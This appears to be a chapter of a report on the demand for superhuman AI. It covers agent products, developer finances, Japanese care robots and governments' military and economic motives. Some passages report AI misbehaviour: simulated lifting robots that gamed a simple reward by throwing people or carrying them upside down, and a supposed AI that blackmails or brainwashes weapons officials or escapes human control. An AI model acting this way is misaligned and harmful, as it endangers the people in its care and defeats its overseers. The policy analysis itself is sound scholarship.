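Products now on sale support Gwern's argument about action. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts, and can do so without a prompt, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and extended them on 2 December to people who pay $20 a month. Meta sells a competing agent called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said that over 10 million people in the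 United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Having an account doesn't mean paying for one, and many of those people may only have been curious. But an agent at this price doesn't have to do much. For someone who values an hour at $30, a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself if the agent saves 40 minutes a month, though not if it books one wrong flight. Developers evidently think the demand is real. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that they make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

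The market has mostly favored general systems over the many task-focused ones Drexler pictured. A Dot that reads a message, compares hotels and pays for a room does three jobs that would otherwise be divided among separate services. Developers now train one large model and sell it for thousands of purposes, as the cost argument predicts. They have also made adaptation cheaper. A model with "computer use" operates ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so nobody has to build a connection to each program. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that one early tester praised this feature despite having "genuinely hated" other parts of OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

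Drexler was closer to the truth in separating products from the process that develops them. OpenAI trains, tests and releases the model that a Dot runs on, and later replaces it with a successor. The Dot does not redesign itself while it works, and the user decides which accounts it may access. Such agents are general in that they do many kinds of work, but they do not modify themselves. Drexler thought companies had no reason to want self-modifying agents, and so far companies have found little reason to sell them.

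Limits on an agent's freedom may not last, because the reasons for giving it more freedom (fewer instructions to write, fewer human delays) apply again to the next, longer task. A company that is happy with an agent that runs for an hour has much the same reasons to want one that runs for a month, which would have to set many more of its own goals.

### Why continue past human level?

None of this yet requires superhuman AI. A company that only wants its invoices processed could use a system no more capable than an average employee.

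No developer is likely to build an AI that only matches an average employee at everything, because AI abilities are uneven. A model may outperform any solicitor on legal knowledge and still misread a simple diagram. To replace an average employee completely, a developer has to raise the model's worst skills to the employee's level, and it has no reason to make the best skills worse. The first system that is at least average at everything will therefore be far above average at many things. This won't make it more intelligent than the most intelligent human, but a developer aiming only for human-level AI will still go some way past that level.

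Speed gives buyers a reason to want more capable AI. In the project with ten hours of human review, the company can remove the reviewers only if it trusts the AI's judgement at least as much as theirs. If the reviewers are the company's best people, an AI of average ability isn't good enough. The more of its work a company has already automated, the more it gains from an AI better than its senior staff.

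Exceptional ability is most valuable in work where adding more people of average ability can't make up for its absence. A hospital with a baffling case gains more from one outstanding diagnostician than from a hundred average ones. In trading, litigation and computer security, the value of a skill depends on how skilled the opponent is, so a company whose rival has human-level AI will want something better. Both reasons apply to research. A thousand average chemists may never find the drug that one exceptional chemist would, and only whoever gets there first receives the patent.

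For AI developers, the most valuable research is research on AI itself. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have legal reasons to describe such risks to investors in strong terms, but it is still striking that Anthropic told potential shareholders that its survival depends on improving beyond its current products.

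The market for models shows why developers fear displacement. Open-weight models trail the leaders by four to ten months, so a developer that stopped improving would soon be selling a model no better than those customers could download. OpenAI's recent trouble suggests that buyers react quickly. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the company's sales have barely grown in two months, at least partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. Meanwhile, Google's Neon model has been taking market share. Anthropic also faces pressure on prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026.

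So even if most buyers would be content with human-level AI, developers might not be. Competition will push the price of abilities that many developers can offer towards the cost of running them, so the profit will come from abilities that only the leader can offer. This argument is weaker for a developer with other ways to keep its customers, such as a popular phone or office suite.

### Revenue that developers have already earned

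Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because a company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts. Nolan reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to the price of compute bought at short notice. Its expenses also included $2 billion to match employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit.

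OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Its "annualised revenue" was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 per cent below its internal target. Annualised revenue is an estimate, not money already received, and companies usually calculate it by assuming that revenue from a short period will continue for a year. OpenAI's figure combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Landymore also reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, though Forlini's source puts its reserves at $130 billion.

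Customers clearly want what these companies sell. Few businesses have increased their quarterly revenue twelvefold in a year. But the revenue comes from today's models, so it is evidence of demand for capable agents and only indirect evidence of demand for superhuman ones.

### Revenue that investors expect

The spending is much larger than the revenue. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would sell $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, about a sixth of what the four companies expect to spend this year. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and the four companies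 have many other customers.

Some of the money comes from lenders. The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as in 2025 and around 8 per cent of all bonds from financially sound companies. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank also put the cloud companies' potential exposure, which includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, at slightly over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

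Shareholders have been just as willing to invest. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. A day later the company set the price at $83, despite growing concern about an AI bubble (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, 2026). The IPO was the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). By 4 December the shares were 45 per cent above the offer price.

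The offer valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Suppose buyers at that price want a return of 10 per cent a year for ten years, and that Anthropic will then keep a quarter of its revenue as profit and its shares will sell for 25 times that profit. After ten years, the company would have to be worth about $3.9 trillion and take in about $620 billion a year, nine times its current rate. If it charged half the wage of each worker it replaced, and the average wage was $100,000, it would need to replace about 12 million workers.

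That is an enormous number for one company, but the work could be ordinary office work. Investors can therefore justify the price without believing in superhuman AI, though they have to believe that AI systems will be general enough to do millions of different jobs and that Anthropic will stay far enough ahead to charge for them.

Anthropic is tied to the same expectation because it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the current rate. A company in this position can't easily decide that its present models are good enough. But Anthropic's shareholders have less power over that decision than usual. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters,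 and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The directors may lawfully turn down a profitable system, but the company would still have to pay for the data centres.

The Bank of England warns in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that trouble in one place is more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a developer that spends the money on the same company's computers. The cloud company then records revenue that came from its own investment. Alphabet and Microsoft both announced strong cloud growth in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*), but such growth overstates demand when the buyer is a developer spending investors' money, because that spending depends on revenue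 that investors only expect.

The Bank also describes repeated swings in what investors think AI companies will earn. On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's sales, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell by 12 per cent. If lenders and shareholders lost confidence for longer, developers could run out of money while still wanting to build. In Chalmers's terms, this would be a situational defeater, not a motivational one. The shortage of money might be temporary, since the chips and data centres would still exist after their owners went bankrupt, and the next developer could buy them cheaply.

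## What does the demand for care robots show?

Most customers for general-purpose agents want help with office work. The market for the care of old and disabled people is different because much of the work is physical and governments pay for a large part of it. If any everyday need is a reason to build a machine as capable as a person, care probably is.

Japan has the most pressing need. In September 2026, 29.6 per cent of its population was aged 65 or over, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). Japan's health ministry, 厚生労働省, in *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), counts about 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and expects the country to need 2.72 million by 2040. The workforce fell to 2.126 million in 2023, its first fall since Japan introduced long-term care insurance in 2000, and grew by only 487 people in 2024, 凤凰网 reports. Reaching 2.72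 million by 2040 would take about 37,000 extra workers every year. 溝川, in *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (2026), reports that 64 per cent of nursing homes surveyed in late 2025 were short of staff, by 5.5 people on average, although 65 per cent already employed foreign workers.

Homes can't easily solve this by paying more. The government fixes the prices they charge, and care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7 per cent above the average minimum wage, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). These low wages also limit what a robot is worth to a home. At 965 yen an hour, 2,000 hours of work cost 1.93 million yen, or about $19,000 at the study's rate of 100 yen to the dollar. A robot that replaced one worker for those hours each year would have to cost less than that per year, including repairs, to save the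 home money. Homes have a large need for help but little money to buy robots, which is one reason so much of the funding for care robots comes from the state.

Other countries are following Japan. *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that people aged 65 or over make up 22.5 per cent of the French population and that French nursing homes have 614,721 places. Eggleston and colleagues write that China, South Korea, Italy and Germany are under similar pressure.

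### A morning in a nursing home

One hypothetical resident is an 88-year-old woman with mild dementia and a weak left arm. When she sits up at seven, a sensor under her mattress alerts the staff. A single-purpose device does this job well because it only has to detect a change in weight.

A carer then moves her into a wheelchair. A hoist can take her weight, but the carer still has to roll her onto the sling, guide her legs and watch her face for signs of pain. Dressing her is harder to mechanise because cloth changes shape as it moves, her arm is stiff, and she will lean forward only if somebody asks in a way she understands.

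A dispenser can release an elderly woman's tablets on time, but it can't tell whether this morning's dizziness is a reason to call the nurse before she takes the one for blood pressure. A talking robot can chat with her, but if she says that her husband, who died ten years ago, is coming at noon, a good answer depends on how she reacted the last time she was told of his death. A monitor can raise the alarm if she falls. A carer who knows her may notice earlier that her hip hurts, because she has left her egg at breakfast and is sitting oddly.

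Halfway through the next lift, the woman being lifted grabs the bed rail just as a man in the corridor shouts that he has fallen. The carer has to put her down safely and decide what to do first.

Narrow machines can do the parts of this work that an engineer can specify in advance as a weight, a time or a movement. The rest needs perception, dexterity, language and judgement together, often within the same few seconds. Somebody also has to fetch, attach and put away each separate machine. A robot that could do the whole morning's work would therefore be worth much more to the home than ten devices that each did a tenth of it. But the robot would need no more intelligence than a good care assistant has.

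### What care robots can do so far

Japanese carers lift patients about 40 times a day, so lifting is an obvious first task for care robots. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) describe how AIREC, a wheeled humanoid robot, picked up a medical mannequin from a bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without human help. They believe no humanoid had done this before. Japanese robots moved real people between 2006 and 2015, but a carer had to do parts of the job, such as lifting the legs.

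AIREC learned the movement in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The researchers first trained a version with an ordinary reward for bringing the person closer to the wheelchair. They trained it five times in the harder of two test settings, and only one of the resulting simulated robots made a proper transfer. Of the other four, one carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person into the air and one flipped the person through a full circle.

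The researchers then gave the robot three kinds of guidance. They rewarded it for bringing its arms and body close to chosen points on the person, such as the shoulders and thighs. It earned almost nothing for transport if its hands and forearms moved too far from those points. They also suggested a rough path around obstacles for the person's body. With this guidance, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every training run.

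The physical demonstration was more modest than the simulations. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, and AIREC replayed a recorded movement without adjusting to what was happening. Some attempts failed. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50-kilogram person would require about 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's are rated at 220. They consider safety the more fundamental problem, because stronger motors exist but nobody can yet guarantee that a typical neural network won't produce a dangerous movement after a small change in the situation.

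Care robots need to be very reliable. Suppose the staff of a large home lift residents 1,000 times a day. A robot that dropped one person in every 10,000 lifts would succeed 99.99 per cent of the time and still drop somebody every ten days.

Commercial humanoids have mostly started with jobs that don't involve touching anyone. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) reported that 1X's robots could do basic cleaning and Figure's could put away groceries, but that humanoids still walked slowly and awkwardly. 1X was then testing a soft, knitted-fabric model for household chores. In 2026, a hospital in Nagoya tried out a wheeled humanoid that carries dishes on a tray (Udinmwen, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, 2026). Another robot in Japan shakes out T-shirts and spreads them flat. Its developers want to have the robot take over work that care staff need not do themselves,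 according to *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (서, 2026).

These are demonstrations and trials, and none of them shows a robot running a household alone. Homes are also difficult for robots because there are so many kinds of rare situations that a robot would often face one. Sexton gives the example of two people choking at once. He expects such cases to cause less trouble for a slow, light humanoid than for a self-driving car. That is fair for housework, but a robot holding a frail person has much less room for error.

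Chinese companies are trying to automate more intimate care. 凤凰网 reports that Shenzhen Zuowei Technology designed its Tianshu and Tianji humanoids to help disabled old people use the toilet, bathe, eat and dress, and that care homes and community centres in several places are trying similar products. The report gives no figures for how often such machines succeed without help.

### What governments fund and what homes use

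The Japanese government funds research on AIREC, a general-purpose robot, through Moonshot, a programme that aims to free everyone from worry about care by 2050. *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, by project leader Sugano, states the aim as "One Robot can do everything." By 2030, the robot is meant to cook, change nappies, help people walk, give bed baths and perform ultrasound scans. By 2040, it is meant to carry out nursing and minor treatment with some human involvement, and after 2050 to perform invasive medical procedures on its own. In 2025, AIREC rolled a man onto his side, one of the movements needed to change a nappy (Star-Advertiser, *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly*, 2025).

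Sugano accepts that dedicated machines can do many of these jobs, but says it is a different problem to build one robot that does them all without changes to its surroundings. Miller and colleagues defend the humanoid on cost because advances in sensing and control on one machine can serve many care tasks. They add that, unlike a hoist, it could accompany a disabled person away from the bedside, even on a flight or over rough ground.

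The government also helps nursing homes buy robots, and most of these are narrow machines. Under 厚生労働省's *介護テクノロジー導入支援事業*, a home could claim up to 1 million yen for a robot that helps with lifting or bathing in the 2025 financial year, and up to 300,000 yen for other types. Yet in a national survey in October 2025, 66.7 per cent of residential homes used bed sensors every day and only 9.1 per cent used lifting aids, according to Actu Alt Plus. Across all types of care service, 1 per cent used robots that talk with residents. Officials seem to have noticed this pattern, and the newer rules in 奈良県's *介護テクノロジー導入支援事業実施要綱* concentrate support on monitors, record-keeping software and intercoms because these are confirmed to save time.

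So homes have bought the devices that were reliable and affordable. The need for a general robot has not yet created a market for one. Homes might still buy a general robot that worked, but nobody can sell them one.

### Do the robots help?

The best evidence is about the narrow machines. Eggleston and colleagues found that 26 per cent of the 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a survey in 2017 had at least one robot. The most common type, in 14.9 per cent of homes, was a monitor that detects whether a resident has left the bed or fallen. Only 7.7 per cent had robots for lifting, some of which the carer wears.

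Nursing homes that buy robots tend to be larger and are more likely to have a personnel manager, so comparing them directly with other homes can't show what the robots did. The researchers therefore used differences in public subsidy between prefectures, some of which planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others. If these plans affected staffing only by leading more homes to buy robots, the staffing differences associated with the plans show the robots' effect.

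By this method, homes with robots employed 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses, and fewer of these homes had trouble keeping staff. The whole increase came from workers on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. The survey didn't record hours, so some homes may have replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers. The effect is also surprisingly large given that most of the robots were monitors, and the direct comparison showed only 3 to 8 per cent more staff. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that robots did not obviously destroy jobs.

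*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later study by three of the same researchers, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, found smaller effects in the same direction. Doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with 3 per cent more care staff, or about 1.2 people per home, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. Homes with more robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of bedsores, but robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and better-run homes may both buy more monitors and prevent more bedsores.

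In Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, the anthropologist James Wright recounts a less successful introduction of robots. He spent three months with engineers on a large Japanese care-robot project and seven months in a care home that tried three robots: a robotic seal, a talking humanoid and a lifting robot called Hug. Over 80 per cent of the care workers had back pain, so he expected them to welcome Hug, but they rejected it, perhaps more firmly than the other two. Some wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move a resident "like a piece of luggage".

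The robots also took time away from the residents, because staff had to clean, store, update and move them. The home eventually stopped using all three, though it kept its iPads for record-keeping and later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners.

Wright studied one home, and he finished his doctorate in 2018, so the robots he studied were much less capable than those of 2026. But his account is compatible with the surveys. A bed monitor stays where it is and saves a carer a walk down the corridor at night, while a carer has to bring a lifting robot to the bed and operate it, which can take more time than the robot saves. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in early 2020, and over 85 per cent agreed that lifting robots reduce physical strain. Five years later, less than a tenth of homes used them daily.

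The extra work that Wright describes is partly a reason to build general robots, which could fetch themselves, get ready and put themselves away. Better engineering would not solve the other problem he found as easily, because if carers regard lifting as part of their relationship with a resident, a more capable machine takes over more of what they value.

### What the people receiving care want

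The people who buy care robots are rarely the ones who receive the care, and the two groups want different things. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that older people most want help to avoid falls, while carers want help with moving people. An older Popular Science article, *Some Japanese Patients Shun Robot Helpers*, describes patients who preferred a human touch. Eggleston and colleagues cite a Hungarian survey in which people caring for relatives welcomed robots for movement and emergency calls but were more hesitant about using them for feeding and personal care.

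Some disabled people take the opposite view. Henry Evans, who became mute and quadriplegic after a stroke in 2002, calls robots "the best hope for significant independence" for people with severe disabilities. Miller and colleagues, who quote him, point out that someone who needs a carer to get out of bed can get up only when a carer is free. Such a person may find it less undignified to be helped by a robot than to wait.

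Even a resident who accepts the robot could lose human company because of it. Supporters expect robots to give carers more time to talk with residents and comfort them, but 凤凰网 raises the possibility that once machines do every task a manager can count, the remaining human work will be hard to justify in a budget. The Japanese studies found no loss of staff, but they covered a country with a severe shortage of workers and robots that could replace very few of them.

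These objections would reduce demand for robots in intimate care but not eliminate it, because a person who has nobody to lift them may have to stay in bed without a robot.

### Would anyone need a superhuman carer?

The demand for care is strong evidence that people want machines with general abilities, but much weaker evidence that they want machines more intelligent than any human. A carer doesn't have to outwit an opponent, and two ordinary carers are usually more useful than one brilliant one. A nursing home would gladly pay for superhuman strength or for a robot that never tires at night, but neither requires superhuman intelligence. Better judgement would prevent some accidents, though much of the remaining danger from AIREC comes from its motors, its limited sense of touch and the lack of guarantees about its movements.

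Medicine is the main exception. The later stages of the AIREC plan include surgery, where patients would want the best surgeon available. People also need care because of conditions such as stroke and dementia, and most would rather be cured than well looked after. A superhuman medical researcher might be worth far more to them than a superhuman carer. But that is a demand for medical research, which a government could fund without building care robots.

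Research on care robots could still unintentionally bring superhuman AI closer if it improved the models that the leading developers train. Sexton notes that some researchers think human-level AI will require experience of the physical world. If they are right, work on robots would provide that experience. So far, AI development seems to have helped robotics more than robotics has helped AI. Newer robots use models that combine language with vision, which companies built mainly for other purposes. Tetsuya Ogata, a Waseda professor who works on AIREC, told NVIDIA that few people believed in using robots for care before generative AI.

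AIREC's lifting skill needed very little compute. Miller and colleagues trained it in about an hour on one consumer graphics card, using methods specific to moving objects and bodies. Public spending on care robots is small too. The Japanese fund that pays for the purchase subsidies and other things had 9.7 billion yen in the 2025 financial year. Even at 100 yen to the dollar, that is about 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026.

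Demand for care robots could contribute more to the development of superhuman AI if millions of homes bought robots that relied on a leading developer's model. The developer could then spend the revenue on more intelligent systems, even though the people in those homes had wanted only reliable physical help. At present, the leading developers would have almost the same money and reasons to continue if nobody had ever tried to build a care robot.

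## Why would governments want it?

Chalmers's audience at West Point expected that the American government would not prevent superhuman AI, because it would fear that a foreign power would build it first. Chalmers reasons that an American superhuman AI would carry risks for the United States, but a Chinese one would look far riskier to the American government. He adds that one might expect an arms race once governments understand what an intelligence explosion could do.

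A government needs a much weaker reason to allow superhuman AI than to build it. The fear that somebody else will get there first is enough for it to leave its companies alone. A government that pays for the work must expect something in return. It might hope for military advantage, economic growth, independence from foreign suppliers, prestige or better public services. These motives differ in how capable the AI has to be and in whether it matters who has it first.

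### Military advantage

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published several papers on how advanced AI could affect national security. One of them, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, discusses what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. With such a workforce, a country might find enough weaknesses in an enemy's networks to cripple the enemy's cyber defences in one strike.

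*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a state with AI-designed drones or cyberweapons could subdue its enemies but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. At the higher level, it could also escape nuclear retaliation, for instance by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage.

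The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain this advantage. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, which is close to superhuman AI. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels. Those who want to race seem to assume that at some level, a one-level lead is enough to dominate all rivals, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

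A lead that large would be hard to keep. Rivals can train their own models on the leader's output, as some Chinese companies reportedly do already, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-funded foreign spies. A rival that could neither copy nor steal the model might sabotage the leader's data centre.

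An intelligence explosion could make a short lead much more valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case where automated AI research makes progress ten times faster. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that development this fast also makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use.

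The leader would also have to turn intelligence into weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a state with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to manufacture the drones and reorganise its army around them. Both tasks involve thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

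Even with the weapons, disarming a nuclear power would be extremely difficult. To take invented numbers, suppose the enemy has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is about 13 per cent. If the attacker's success rate per warhead is 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 per cent, which still leaves almost a one-in-five risk of retaliation. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chances. An attack on the enemy's command network might disable all the weapons at once, but countries can disconnect these networks from the outside world. A country that feared a perfect missile defence could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

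Fearon concludes that a conflict between nuclear powers would still resemble an auction more than a wrestling match. The stronger wrestler usually wins, but a weaker nuclear power can win if it cares more about the outcome and so accepts a higher risk of nuclear war. This is why North Korea, despite its tiny economy, is quite secure against an American invasion. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, suggests that humans trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

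Fearon's argument is convincing for the systems that governments can now foresee, and it implies a much smaller reward for coming first. But motives depend on what leaders believe, and Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that a government may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if the strike is technically impossible.

### The threat of sabotage

The same fear could deter a government from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. If a rival's project goes wrong, an uncontrolled AI endangers everyone, and if it succeeds, the rival can dictate terms. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project either way, which would be what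 Chalmers calls active prevention, here by foreign governments.

A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, beginning by spying on the rival project. It might then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If this failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes in the past. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's with malicious software, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's.

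Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position, because data centres are so hard to protect. A data centre above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. To keep the stalemate stable, they recommend that states place data centres far from cities, let rivals inspect them and agree not to fortify them. The stalemate might postpone superintelligence without a treaty, though they do not expect it to last for decades.

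According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires that each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. Monitoring is difficult because the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a dangerous system the next. The threat of sabotage must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless activity, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave saboteurs without an obvious target. They expect sabotage to slow AI development but not to stop it permanently.

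Deterrence also fails if a government would rather gamble than lose. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

A government that fears a rival's AI can also prepare to withstand it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This requires advanced AI for defence, but not winning a race to AGI.

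### Economic growth

Governments want economic growth because it raises incomes and tax revenue and supports military power. A paper on international security published by OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI could strengthen this link. A country's output has always depended partly on the size of its workforce, but if AI agents can replace skilled workers, a country with enough chips can in effect expand its workforce by running more agents.

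A government has a strong reason to want capable AI in its economy, but a weaker reason to want its own companies to build superhuman AI first. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists five separate AI races between nations: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market, to use AI for military and intelligence purposes, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. The benefits of developing AGI take years to arrive, and accidents and misuse reduce them.

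For example, one country might adopt advanced AI now and gain $100 billion a year, but lose $60 billion a year to accidents, fraud and disrupted services. A more careful country that starts two years later might gain the same amount and lose only $20 billion a year. The second country catches up four years after the first one starts, when each has a net gain of $160 billion, and then pulls ahead. These figures are invented, and they assume that the late starter can still buy the technology and that the leader does not learn from its mistakes. If the leader's companies captured most of the world market in those two years, starting late would cost much more.

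### Dependence on a foreign supplier

A country that buys AI from abroad risks the supplier raising its prices or a foreign government cutting off access. Either would matter little for a translation app, but a great deal once hospitals, banks and the army rely on the same few models.

Smaller countries have begun to pay for their own models. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to develop national models, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading foreign ones. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model whose training data and methods are also public. Neither programme aims at superintelligence. A country that wants independence needs a model good enough to rely on, and it can get one cheaply by adapting an open-weight model that trails the leaders by four to ten months. But the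 Korean target rises as the leading models improve. If the leading companies built superhuman AI, a country with that target would have to build something close to it.

Export controls make the fear of dependence more reasonable. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future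 of Chinese AI* (2026).

The United States controls the hardware, and it restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese AI. These restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips. However, Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Such sales to its main rival suggest that the government does not believe the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world.

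### Prestige and public services

Prestige is hard to separate from the other motives, because politicians who want to impress voters will usually talk about security or jobs. It is most visible in official announcements. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the department's AI programme as an effort to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". Unlike growth, prestige goes mainly to whoever comes first, so a government could want to build superhuman AI first even if the country would do as well by buying it later. There is little evidence that any government would spend hundreds of billions of dollars for prestige alone.

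Public services create a steadier demand for AI. Governments already use it for administration, and Japan subsidises robots for its nursing homes. A tax office or benefits agency mostly needs software that is cheap and makes few mistakes, so human-level AI would be more than enough. The main exception is scientific and medical research, where outstanding ability matters most.

The American government is paying for this kind of research through the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing.

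### What the United States and China are paying for

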